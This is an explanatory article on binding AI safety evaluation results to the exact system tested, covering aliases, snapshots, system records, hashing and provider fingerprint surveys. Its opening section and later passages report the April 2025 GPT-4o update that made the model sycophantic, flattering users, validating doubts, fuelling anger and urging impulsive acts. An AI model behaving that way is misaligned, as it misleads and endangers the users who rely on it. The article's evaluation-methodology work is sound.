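# Tying an AI safety result to the exact system that was tested

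## What a safety result refers to

An AI safety evaluation tests how an AI system behaves in situations where bad behaviour could hurt someone. Testers give the system a set of questions or tasks, score its responses by rules set in advance, and publish the result. Hospitals choosing a chatbot, regulators, and researchers building on the finding may then rely on that result. Often they can link it to a particular product only by the product's name, and the provider can change nearly everything about the product without changing the name.

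In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models in its ChatGPT assistant, and then reversed the update, without changing the model's name. The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's messages, to reduce the worst of this behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

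OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted about the update on 25 April, and the entry for that day in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* lists better handling of memories, better problem-solving in science and "subtle changes" to how the model responds. Readers could not have predicted the flattery from this entry, which also gives no version number to tell the new GPT-4o from the old one. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change in behaviour that the provider has not publicly linked to a named version and a date. By that standard the April update was silent even though OpenAI announced it. According to Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025), the update at first reached only ChatGPT, and not developers who used GPT-4o through the API, the interface by which other software sends requests to a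 model. For a few days, the name GPT-4o therefore referred to two different systems, one in ChatGPT and one in the API.

### One message through a deployed assistant

Suppose a pharmacy chain runs an assistant on a large provider's model, and a customer asks whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood pressure tablets. The message may well go through all of these steps, though their order varies between products and some products skip a few.

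OpenAI presents GPT-5 as a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that picks which one answers. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) points out that this makes it unclear what "the model" is. In October 2025 OpenAI described moving conversations with signs of acute distress to a different model from the one the user had selected. A tester who selected a model to see how it handles such conversations could therefore get another model's answers, although ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

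The next components are the system prompt and retrieval. The pharmacy's developers might use the system prompt to forbid advice on children's doses. The retrieval component searches a collection of documents called the retrieval corpus, in this case the pharmacy's leaflets, and adds matching passages to the model's input. If someone replaces the ibuprofen leaflet, the answer may change even though the software hasn't.

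A model is a very large set of learned numbers, called weights, and a snapshot is one fixed version of them. A name like GPT-4o is an alias that the provider can switch from one snapshot to another. The weights run on particular hardware and serving software, under settings such as how much randomness to allow and how long the model may reason before it answers. These settings can also change. In January 2026, OpenAI mistakenly lowered the "Extended" reasoning time of GPT-5.2 Thinking, then restored it on 4 February.

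The model may then call a tool, such as a database of drug interactions. The harness, the software around the model, passes the request to the database and returns the result to the model. Separate components called safeguards can block the customer's question before it reaches the model or the answer before it reaches the customer.

All of this together is the *configuration*, meaning everything on the system's side that can affect its behaviour. Testing each part separately does not replace testing the whole. OpenAI's early assessment of the April update was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have made the model sycophantic when combined.

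### One test item through a dataset and a grader

The measurement also has several parts. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes benchmarking as grading a model's responses to a standardised set of questions that stay the same over time, using criteria the evaluators set in advance. For example, *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) uses questions from two datasets, BBQ, which tests for social bias, and SafetyBench, which covers seven categories of safety.

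Each item is a multiple-choice question with a recorded correct answer. The testers' software puts the question into a fixed format and sends it to the system. The system replies with an option letter and its wording, sometimes along with a paragraph of explanation and links. A grader, which can be a program, another model or a person, decides whether the response passes. In this study, the grader compared the chosen option with the recorded answer. A rule then combines hundreds of these decisions into a single score.

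Every step involves a choice that a reader of the score cannot see. Encarnación and colleagues put each question three times under each set of conditions, because the same question can get different answers on different tries. Under the worst conditions, 21% of the BBQ questions got different answers. They left refusals out of the accuracy score and counted them separately. Even a carefully made score is a stand-in for what people care about. As CSET notes, nobody tests for biological risk by carrying out an attack, so testers measure something related, such as whether the model can supply the relevant facts.

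### Two assertions in one claim

*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) distinguishes two assertions in the statement "this system is safe". The substantive assertion is that testers examined some configuration and it passed. The referential assertion is that people who use the system's name now reach that same configuration. A bad test undermines the substantive assertion, whereas an update undermines the referential one. After an update, the substantive assertion can still be true of a configuration that nobody can reach any more.

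Their definitions begin with a set $\mathcal{I}$ of identifiers (names, version strings and so on) and a set $\mathcal{S}$ of configurations. A *resolution* is a mapping from identifiers to configurations:

$$r: \mathcal{I} \to \mathcal{S} \cup \{\bot\}$$

The symbol $\bot$ means that the identifier does not lead to any configuration. For a hosted model, $r$ is the process that determines which system answers a request to a model name. The result can depend on the time, user, region or account type, so $r(i;c)$ stands for the configuration that identifier $i$ reaches in circumstances $c$.

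A resolution is *stable* for an identifier $i$ over a context $C$, written $stable(r,i,C)$, if $r(i;c)$ is the same for every $c$ in $C$. The context might be a month, a country, a group of users, or a mix of these. A claim about the system called $i$, for use in context $C$, is *bound* if $stable(r,i,C)$ holds and $r(i) \neq \bot$. Otherwise it is *unbound*, and a later reader cannot reliably tell from the name which configuration the testers examined.

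The condition about $\bot$ looks redundant, but a name that leads nowhere every single time is perfectly stable.

Suppose a tester tried GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Wednesday 23 April and reported that it passed a test for flattery. Suppose also that in the April update, OpenAI changed only what it has described.

| When | What "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT led to |
|---|---|
| Wednesday 23 April 2025 | the old model, $s_1$ |
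| Saturday 26 April | the updated model, $s_2$ |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | the updated model with an edited system prompt, $s_3$ |
| Wednesday 30 April | the old model, $s_1$ (if the old prompt came back too) |
| After 13 February 2026, when OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT | nothing, $\bot$ |

The claim is bound if $C$ is 23 April alone, but unbound if $C$ is the whole week, because the name led to three configurations that week. Somebody who read the result on Saturday and opened ChatGPT used $s_2$, which the tester had learned nothing about. Even the one-day claim may be unbound, because OpenAI tries out candidate models on a small number of users before a launch, so some users could already have been talking to $s_2$ on 23 April.

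Ristea and Mavroudis count a resolution as unstable when the identifier reaches more than one "materially different" configuration. The weakness in these definitions is that somebody has to decide what is material. A strict reading would leave almost every claim about a hosted model unbound, since the provider's machines and software change all the time (their survey of OpenAI's backend fingerprints found dozens of values behind even a dated model name), while a loose reading would let a provider dismiss any change. Materiality should probably depend on the claim. On 12 May 2025, OpenAI edited GPT-4o's instructions so that it would call the image generator when it should. That edit matters a lot to a claim about harmful images and probably very little to one about flattery, though confirming the latter would require running the flattery test again.

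Users don't always need a name to keep referring to the same system. OpenAI's Sunday-night edit and the rollback both changed what the name referred to, and both were improvements. Ristea and Mavroudis treat how stable a name should be as a design choice and point to Git, which programmers use to track versions of their code. A Git branch is a name that moves along as the code changes. A commit hash is an identifier that Git computes from the content, so it always refers to the same content. Programmers use both, but they cite the commit hash when they report a bug.

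### How a software notice does it

For decades, security notices for conventional software have been able to identify the versions they apply to. In December 2021, a severe flaw became public in Log4j, a free logging library inside many business applications and cloud services. CISA's *Apache Releases Log4j Version 2.15.0 to Address Critical RCE Vulnerability Under Exploitation* (2021), a notice from the US government's cybersecurity agency, lists the affected versions as 2.0-beta9 to 2.14.1. An administrator can check which version a server runs to see whether the notice applies. This works because nobody alters version 2.14.1 after its release.

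The official entry for the Log4j flaw, MITRE's *CVE-2021-44228* (2021), is inconsistent about whether version 2.15.0 is vulnerable. The written description puts the flaw in versions "through 2.15.0", with a few exceptions, while the version list marks 2.15.0 as unaffected. This is probably because 2.15.0 only switched the dangerous feature off by default, and 2.16.0 removed it. Still, there is no doubt about which piece of software is in question, and anyone can download it and check. An attacker can use the flaw only where a feature called message lookup substitution is on, so even for Log4j an administrator has to know more than the version number. For a hosted model, an outsider usually has neither the settings nor a copy of the software.

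### Three ways a pass can mislead

*The served system changed.* This happened with GPT-4o, and it is routine. OpenAI's release notes list updates to GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 and to GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026 that left the names unchanged. Ristea and Mavroudis stress that such changes don't require bad faith, since maintenance, safety fixes and gradual rollouts all alter the served system. Outsiders have little means of checking. Abraham and Bucknall looked at nine providers and could not match a served system to an evaluated one at any of them.

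*A different system was tested.* Testers usually use the API, but most of the public uses an app. To measure the difference for GPT-5.3 Instant, Encarnación and colleagues sent the same 401 questions through both, with web search on and off, and collected 4,812 responses within one week. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Dataset and search setting | API | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
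| BBQ, search off | 81.9 | 79.1 |
| BBQ, search on | 77.8 | 75.9 |
| SafetyBench, search off | 88.5 | 85.9 |
| SafetyBench, search on | 80.6 | 84.4 |

A tester who used the API without search would report 88.5% on SafetyBench, but people using ChatGPT with search get a system that scores 84.4%. That gap is modest, and the gaps on BBQ are small enough that chance could account for them. However, answers from the API differed from ChatGPT's more often than repeated answers from the same system differed from each other, so chance doesn't explain all of the difference. ChatGPT has layers that the bare API lacks, including its own system prompt and moderation. Search changed the SafetyBench scores enough to reverse which of the two scored higher.

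It is hard to predict whether a model will behave worse through its API or in its chat product. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit by Kirgis and colleagues, compared the two in long simulated conversations. GPT-4o's average sycophancy was 1.98 through the API and 1.66 in ChatGPT, while GPT-5's was nearly the same in both, at 0.77 and 0.78. As *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) points out, Kirgis and colleagues reported no statistical test of the difference, so the GPT-4o gap is suggestive at best. If it is real, an API test would have overstated GPT-4o's sycophancy in ChatGPT.

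A safety score can change because the grading rule changed, even if the system did not. Suppose a system answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, gets 8 wrong and refuses 12. If the grader leaves refusals out, the score is 80 out of 88, or 91%. If refusals count as failures, it is 80%, and if they count as safe behaviour, it is 92%. In the study by Encarnación and colleagues, the rule hardly mattered because only six of the 2,376 BBQ responses were refusals. On a test of dangerous requests, where the system is supposed to refuse, the rule would determine the result.

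When a second team repeats a safety test and gets a different number, the original claim may be wrong, the method may differ, or the system may have changed. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that a failed replication alone doesn't reveal which explanation is right. To find out, the second team needs a *system record*, a written list of every component of the configuration, plus the dataset and grader, each with its exact version.

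A full record makes a claim traceable but does not make it true, so Ristea and Mavroudis call stability of reference necessary but not sufficient. For example, before the April launch, OpenAI tested the same update it was about to release. Its evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no evaluation in the launch process tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users. Even the most careful record of those tests would have shown only that the right model had passed, not that it was sycophantic. After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process.

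## Writing the record of the tested system

Published results rarely come with enough information to write a system record. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 results on 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the results lacked at least one setting from a minimal set needed to reproduce the score.

### The fields

A complete record has these fields:

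| Field | What to write down | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | The dated or numbered identifier, or a hash of the weights if the tester has them | An alias can move to different weights |
| Tokenizer and chat template | The version of each | The tokenizer cuts text into the units a model reads, and the template marks who is speaking, so both shape the model's real input |
| Numerical precision | Bits per weight, and the method of any rounding (quantisation) | Rounded weights can give different answers |
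| Serving software | The program that runs the model, its version, the hardware and the longest input it accepts | The same weights can behave differently under different software |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, top-p (both control randomness) and maximum answer length | They affect how much answers vary and where they stop |
| Reasoning effort | The setting or the budget | A model that reasons for longer may answer differently |
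| System prompt | The full text | It affects every conversation |
| Harness | The Git commit of its code | It controls what the model sees and whether it can try again |
| Tools | Name, version, permissions and the description that the model receives | Their results become part of the model's input |
| Retrieval corpus and index | The documents, and the index that the software searches | Different passages can lead to different answers |
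| Safeguards | Each filter, its version, and whether it was on | A filter may block what the model would have answered |
| Routing rules | Which requests go to which model | Another model may answer |
| Account tier | Free, paid, business and so on | Tiers can have different models and limits |
| Region | Where the requests came from and which endpoint took them | Providers may release changes country by country |
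| Dates | First and last request, with the time zone | They place the result before or after a known change |
| Dataset | Version, subset and number of items | A corrected or shortened dataset can give another score |
| Grader | The program, the model snapshot or the people | Another grader may pass different answers |
| Grader prompt | The full text and the scoring rule, including the rule for refusals | Its wording affects what counts as a pass |

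Testers easily forget to record region and account tier, since neither is part of the software. *Reproducibility Begins Before the First Prompt Is Run*, a post on the blog tairc, lists both among the things an evaluator may need to record.

The record should describe the harness in detail, because a weak harness can make a dangerous ability look absent in a safety test. OpenAI gives the example of a harness that preserves state and retries failed actions, which may let a model finish a task that it never completes in a simpler harness. For claims about the most a system can do, OpenAI wants evaluators to report the harness, the tools, the budget, and the tokens, cost and time used.

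The record also needs to identify the version of a dataset, not just its name. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, gives the example of ProtocolQA, a benchmark about laboratory protocols. For its report on the o3 model, OpenAI replaced the benchmark's multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic, so o3's score is not directly comparable with scores on the original version. Reuel and colleagues trace each score to a particular subset and scoring rule for a similar reason. In their example, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" refers to accuracy on the advanced part of a benchmark called MATH-500.

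The best time to start the record is before the test. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) proposes that evaluators register their plan in advance and later explain where they departed from it. Similarly, the tester can fill in the system record with the intended values first, then have the harness record the actual ones as it runs. If the tester reconstructs the record from memory a month later, it will probably contain the settings they meant to use, even if the run used different ones.

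### How a hash identifies a file

A file name doesn't reliably identify the file's content, because somebody can edit `prompt_v3.txt` without renaming it. A cryptographic hash function instead computes a label, called a *digest* or hash, from the content. SHA-256, a common choice, takes any sequence of bytes, from a one-line prompt to hundreds of gigabytes of weights, and returns a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The same bytes give the same digest on any computer, while even a tiny change gives a completely different one.

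| Text | First 16 digits of its SHA-256 digest |
|---|---|
| hello | `2cf24dba5fb0a30e` |
| Hello | `185f8db32271fe25` |

Two different files can share a digest in principle, because there are more possible files than digests. But with $2^{256}$ possible digests, or about $10^{77}$, the chance of any accidental match among a billion different files is below 1 in $10^{59}$. SHA-256 was also designed to make it infeasible to construct a matching pair on purpose. Many Git repositories still use an older hash function, SHA-1, for which researchers produced a matching pair in 2017. A commit hash is fine for ordinary bookkeeping, but a record that has to withstand deliberate tampering should add a SHA-256 digest of the code.

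Digests also help with files that a tester can't publish. A Canadian government guide, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, advises evaluators to withhold datasets with hazardous content, details of successful attacks on safeguards, and some of the test questions, which could otherwise end up in the training data of later models. It suggests sharing more with trusted bodies than with the public. The public record could then include the digest of a private dataset, and an auditor who receives the file could recompute the digest to check that it is the same dataset.

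This works badly for short or predictable files. If the file contains only a temperature setting, anyone can hash "temperature 0", "temperature 0.1" and so on until one matches. The usual fix is to add a long random string to the file before hashing it, and to keep both private.

### One identifier for the whole configuration

A record with seventeen digests is awkward to cite. To get a single identifier, the tester hashes each component, writes the digests in a list, and hashes the list. If the components are $c_1, \dots, c_k$, their field names are $n_1, \dots, n_k$, and $H$ is the hash function, then

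$$d_i = H(c_i), \qquad D = H(n_1 \Vert d_1 \Vert n_2 \Vert d_2 \Vert \dots \Vert n_k \Vert d_k)$$

where $\Vert$ means writing one thing after another. $D$ is the system identifier. If someone edits the system prompt, its digest changes, so the list changes, and so does $D$. The other lines of the list stay the same, so anyone who has both lists can see which component changed.

The same method works inside a component. For a corpus of a thousand leaflets, the tester can hash each leaflet, list the digests, and use the digest of that list as the corpus's entry. If $D$ changes, someone can trace the change to a single leaflet.

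The list needs a fixed order and text format, because even a stray space or a different line ending changes the output of $H$. It should leave out the dates, or every repeat of the test would give the same configuration a new identifier. The dataset, grader and grader prompt should have a separate list and identifier. A product in use has no grader, so an identifier that covered the grader could never match one computed from the product. A published result would then cite a system identifier, a test identifier and the dates.

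### When the provider holds the component

All of this assumes that the tester has the files, which is mostly true for a model with downloadable weights. For such a model, tairc's *The Missing Metadata in Most Language-Model Claims* suggests recording the repository and revision, a hash of the weights, the quantisation method, the tokenizer version and the software that runs the model. For a model behind an API, it lists only the provider's identifier for the model, the date, the API version if there is one, and any evidence that the identifier was tied to a dated snapshot.

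With a hosted model, the tester can hash only what they send or run themselves, such as the system prompt, the request settings, the harness and the corpus. For the rest they can copy down a name, if the provider gives one. They can put the name in the list and hash it like any other text, but the system identifier then covers the name and not the component. If the provider changes the component and keeps the name, the identifier stays the same. Each entry therefore needs a status:

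- **Hashed:** the tester had the file and computed its digest.
- **Named:** the tester copied a label that somebody else controls, and noted where and when they saw it.
- **Unknown:** the tester has neither a file nor a label.

An entry should never be blank, because a blank could mean that the system has no such component, that the tester forgot to look, or that the provider declined to answer. Writing "none", "not recorded" or "not disclosed, asked on 2 November" shows the reader which of these applies. tairc similarly treats the lack of a snapshot as material information that the report should state.

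"Withheld" means the tester knows the answer but has decided not to publish it. Under STREAM's procedure for this, the developer gives the details to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and publishes a statement from that party in the report.

If the provider later answers a question, the entry goes from unknown to named and the system identifier changes, even though the system has not changed. The tester should keep the old record and note in the new record that it replaces the old one.

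### The pharmacy assistant's record

This example is invented, including the model names and the digests, which are shortened to eight digits. A pharmacy chain's assistant answers customers' questions using Heron-3, a hosted model. In November 2026 the chain tests whether the assistant gives dangerous advice about medicines.

| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | `heron-3-2026-08-14`, API version `2026-09-01` | named |
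| Tokenizer and chat template | not disclosed, asked 2 November | unknown |
| Numerical precision | not disclosed, asked 2 November | unknown |
| Serving software | not disclosed, asked 2 November | unknown |
| Sampling settings | temperature 0.2, top-p 1, at most 600 tokens: `5e0b6a31` | hashed |
| Reasoning effort | "low" | named |
| System prompt | 41 lines: `c41d77e0` | hashed |
| Harness | commit `9f3a1c72` | hashed |
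| Tool description | text that the model receives: `b7720d4e` | hashed |
| Tool | drug-interaction database, supplier's release 2026-10, read-only | named |
| Retrieval corpus | 1,312 leaflets: `e09c5b18` | hashed |
| Index | `3d61f8aa` | hashed |
| Pharmacy's safeguard | filter rules, on: `70fe24c9` | hashed |
| Provider's safeguard | content filter, on, version not disclosed | unknown |
| Routing rules | pharmacy sends everything to Heron-3, provider's own routing not disclosed | unknown |
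| Account tier | business | named |
| Region | EU endpoint | named |
| **System identifier** | **`7be2905c`** | |
| Dataset | 240 questions, version 1.2.0: `a85d13f7` | hashed |
| Grader | `kestrel-2-2026-05-02`, temperature 0 | named |
| Grader prompt | includes the rule that refusals count as failures: `1c94be60` | hashed |
| **Test identifier** | **`52aa0f19`** | |
| Dates | 3 to 5 November 2026, UTC | outside both identifiers |

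Reasoning effort is only a named entry, although the pharmacy chooses the setting and sends it with each request, because the provider decides how much reasoning the model does at "low". The provider can change that amount, as OpenAI did by mistake with GPT-5.2's "Extended" setting.

Suppose the assistant passes, and a week later a pharmacist edits one line of the system prompt.

| | Before | After |
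|---|---|---|
| Line 12 of the system prompt | Do not give doses for children under 12. | Do not give doses for children under 16. |
| Digest of the system prompt | `c41d77e0` | `08b9f2a6` |
| The other sixteen entries | | no change |
| System identifier | `7be2905c` | `e613d84f` |
| Test identifier | `52aa0f19` | `52aa0f19` |

The system that passed was `7be2905c`, but customers are now using `e613d84f`. The new line looks stricter, so the pharmacist may well expect the assistant to pass again, but she can't predict that from the identifier, which changes just as completely when a comma is deleted as when the whole prompt is. However, nobody can make the edit and honestly keep citing the old identifier, and anyone with both lists can find the edited component at once.

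Now suppose that the provider replaces its content filter instead. Nothing in the record changes, so the system identifier remains `7be2905c`. Of the seventeen entries on the system's side, seven are hashed, five are named and five are unknown. A matching identifier shows that the seven hashed files are identical and the five names are the same, but it shows nothing about the five unknown entries. The pharmacy should therefore publish the statuses along with the identifier, because the identifier alone looks far more conclusive than it is.

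### What existing guidance asks for

The best-known official guidance, AI 800-2, still appears to be a draft. NIST, the US government's standards agency, released it on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running tests, and analysing and reporting results. In early December 2026, NIST's list of announcements from the centre responsible included no final version, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because the list also lacked the January draft.

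*Best Practice*, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the NIST draft, AI 800-2, and refers readers to it for more detail on inference settings and on the scaffolding and sandboxes of AI agents. The Network, whose ten members include the UK, the US, Japan and the EU, completed the document in July 2026, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The NIST draft is about benchmarks, so testers should probably not rely on it for the parts that a product adds around a model, such as routing or account tiers.

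The International Network asks evaluators to record much of the field list. It usefully adds that they should keep full logs of both the grader and the tested model, and tag each log as a debugging, development or final run. But its document is largely about capability tests, and leaves out tests of safeguards, tests of agents, and "propensity" tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. The kind of sycophancy test OpenAI lacked in April 2025 is a propensity test. Safety testers can still use the list, but they will have to extend it to cover these tests themselves.

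STREAM has 28 criteria, each worth a full point, half a point or nothing. Only information in the report itself counts, so a developer gets no credit for details published in another paper. One criterion covers the safeguards that were active during the test. This matters because a test run only with safeguards on can make a model look less dangerous than it would be once somebody gets around them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed at the time. Each report contained useful details that the other two lacked, and all three had gaps.

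Evaluation Cards is a database as well as a format, and its figures show large gaps in current reporting. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported a result, the developers had filled in 0.0% of the reproducibility fields and the outside parties 16.6%. The 0.0% may partly reflect how the database collects results, since it might miss a setting that a developer mentions only in the text of a long report. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases, and it is hard to know why without the settings.

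Another problem is that Evaluation Cards maps variants of a model's name to one identifier so that it can combine results from different sources. Reuel and colleagues give the example of "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4". The name "gpt-4" is an alias, while "gpt-4-0613" is a dated snapshot. Merging them makes the database easier to search, but it can discard the distinction that a system record is meant to preserve.

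A bill of materials, an idea from software security, is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. Two common formats now cover AI. CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, added machine-learning models in version 1.5 (2023), and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, added profiles for AI and datasets in version 3.0 (2024). Both have standard fields for a component's version, supplier and hash, so they suit the hashed part of a record well, but they record little about how somebody ran the system on a particular day.

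| Guidance | Fields it names | Not among them |
|---|---|---|
| International Network | model version, provider, known serving details, sampling settings, reasoning effort, prompt templates, code commit, safeguards, scoring configuration | tokenizer, retrieval corpus, routing, account tier, region |
| STREAM's checklist | exact model version, active safeguards, elicitation methods, number and type of items, grader model and grading process | precision, serving software, retrieval corpus, routing, account tier, region |
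| Evaluation Cards' setup items, including those EvalEval lists | sampling settings, output length, prompt template, reasoning, harness version, context handling | safeguards, retrieval corpus, routing, account tier, region |
| SPDX and CycloneDX | component versions, suppliers, hashes, model type, datasets | sampling settings of a test run, reasoning effort, account tier, grader prompt |

The retrieval corpus, routing and account tier are missing from the first three rows, probably because those rows come from people who test models rather than products. For the pharmacy, a replaced leaflet could matter more than anything in the middle column. Until a standard covers these fields, it may be most practical to keep the record as a CycloneDX or SPDX file and put the missing fields in the extensions both formats allow. Existing tools could then read the hashes, but other people's software won't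 be able to interpret the added fields unless testers agree on their names.

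## Fixing the model and how it is served

The pharmacy's record lists its model as `heron-3-2026-08-14`, a name the provider controls. How precisely an entry like this identifies the model depends on how the tester accesses it.

| Way of reaching the model | What it fixes | What others can still change | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alias | Little beyond the name | The weights and everything around them | When the provider drops the name |
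| Snapshot | The weights, on the provider's word | Serving software, hardware, routing, safeguards | On the provider's retirement date |
| Content-hashed deployment | The weights and the code packaged with them | Hardware and the host's own systems | When the owner or host removes it |
| Weights the tester hosts | Weights, software and hardware | Nothing | When the tester chooses |

### Aliases

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, offered its main chat model to developers under the name `deepseek-chat`. Abraham and Bucknall counted ten releases behind that name between May 2024 and December 2025, and DeepSeek's *Change Log* lists an eleventh.

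| From | What `deepseek-chat` led to |
|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | V2-0517 |
| 28 June 2024 | V2-0628 |
| 5 September 2024 | V2.5 |
| 10 December 2024 | V2.5-1210 |
| 26 December 2024 | V3 |
| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 |
| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 |
| 24 April 2026 | V4-Flash, with reasoning off |
| 24 July 2026 | nothing (the end date DeepSeek announced in April) |

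Some of these changes were large. The June 2024 release raised the model's win rate against an older GPT-4 from 41.6% to 68.3% on the Arena-Hard benchmark. The May 2024 release made the model better at following the system prompt, where developers usually put their safety instructions. A test that ran from 20 to 30 September 2025 would have combined answers from three models under one name.

Since DeepSeek published the dates, testers who recorded when they sent each request can work out which model answered. This depends on DeepSeek's log being correct, and the log has at least one mistake. In the entry for 20 January 2025, DeepSeek introduces `deepseek-reasoner` as the new R1 model, then tells developers that the same name gives them V3, probably because someone copied the sentence from the previous entry.

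A model name that includes a version number can still be an alias. On 31 July 2026, DeepSeek updated the model served as `deepseek-v4-flash`, keeping the architecture and size but changing the post-training, the stage that shapes how a model responds. The update applied to the API but not to DeepSeek's app. On 10 September, DeepSeek retired V4 Flash and began sending requests for `deepseek-v4-flash` to V4.1 Flash.

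Aliases can be useful in safety testing. OpenAI offers developers the alias `chat-latest`, which points to the newest model in ChatGPT for paying users. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists updates to it in June, August, October and November 2026. A tester who wants to know how ChatGPT's current model behaves, and will repeat the test after each update, may be better off using this alias than a fixed model that ChatGPT no longer uses. Confusingly, OpenAI calls `chat-latest` a "snapshot" that it will regularly update.

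### Snapshots

A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it refers to a fixed snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the newest dated snapshot of that model, while `claude-sonnet-4-6`, which has the same format, is itself a fixed snapshot. Anthropic dropped dates from its identifiers with the 4.6 generation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation page explains that snapshots let developers lock in a version, but lists only `gpt-6-astra`, with no date. A tester should therefore copy the provider's explanation of the name into the system record, along with the date they read it.

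Even with a true snapshot, the provider can change other parts of the system. Anthropic promises fixed weights for each identifier but says that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, occasionally with small effects on behaviour. As in the pharmacy example, a new safety classifier would not change the recorded name.

Changes in how a model is served can noticeably affect its performance. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug in how its systems encoded images for them. The bug had made both models worse at understanding images, and OpenAI advised developers who use images to rerun their evaluations. Both models kept their names, but anyone who had tested whether GPT-6 Sol recognises dangerous images before the fix had tested a different system from the one served afterwards.

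Snapshots also expire. OpenAI gave six months' notice that it will shut down `gpt-5-2025-08-07` on 11 December 2026, sixteen months after the date in its name. It gave only three months' notice for two dated versions of GPT-4o and one of GPT-4.1, which it will shut down on 14 January 2027, although its policy is to give at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. After the shutdown date, nobody can repeat a test through the ordinary API, so the saved responses are the only evidence left. The shutdown date, which OpenAI's API gives for many models in the `shutdown_date` field, belongs in the record beside the snapshot's name.

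Companies that host the same model can retire it on different dates. Abraham and Bucknall found that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's cloud service Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. A tester who needed to repeat a result could have used Bedrock during that time, though the model would have run on a different company's systems.

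### How much moves behind a snapshot

Responses from OpenAI's older API include a field called `system_fingerprint`, a short string representing the backend configuration that handled the request. It can help developers notice changes behind a model name. Ristea and Mavroudis collected this string from 69,600 calls to six model names between 11 March and 10 May 2026. They sent the same prompt each time, in batches of 100 calls, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed (a number that is supposed to make random choices repeatable). All the calls came from one US account, so any differences between the strings should come from OpenAI's side.

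| Model name | Share of calls with the commonest fingerprint | Distinct fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| `gpt-4o-2024-05-13` | 18.8% | 37 |
| `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` | 14.8% | 77 |
| `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` | 10.2% | 129 |
| `gpt-4o` | 10.4% | 137 |
| `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` | 8.4% | 163 |
| `gpt-4.1` | 7.2% | 223 |

The shares put a limit on how often two calls would match. If $p_j$ is the share of calls with fingerprint $j$, two calls picked at random have the same fingerprint with probability

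$$\sum_j p_j^2 \le \max_j p_j$$

Two calls to `gpt-4o-2024-05-13`, a dated snapshot and the most stable model name in the survey, had at most an 18.8% chance of coming from backends with the same fingerprint.

The fingerprints helped identify which model an alias pointed to. Of the 137 fingerprints seen with `gpt-4o`, 121 were also seen with `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, and none were seen with the other two dated versions of GPT-4o. This fits OpenAI's documentation, which listed the August snapshot as the alias's target at the time.

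Ristea and Mavroudis are right that the fingerprint field is no use as a stable reference. But they compared fingerprints, not answers, so their survey is good evidence that a dated model name covers many backends but doesn't show how many different behaviours it covers. A new fingerprint shows that the backend changed, and the change could be a new server, a software patch or something that alters behaviour. OpenAI has never published exactly what goes into the string. It also warns that responses can differ even when the seed, settings and fingerprint all match.

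Testers can't rely on the field in future anyway. OpenAI has marked it as deprecated and left it out of its newer Responses API.

### Content-hashed deployments

Replicate runs models that other people have packaged and published and, in contrast to `deepseek-chat`, gives each version of a model its own 64-character identifier. According to Replicate's *Model versions*, authors publish a new version when they retrain the model, fix a bug in its code or update a software library, and people can keep using the old one. Under Replicate's *Community models*, anyone who calls a user-published model must specify the version. The response then includes the identifier of the version that produced it, which a harness can log.

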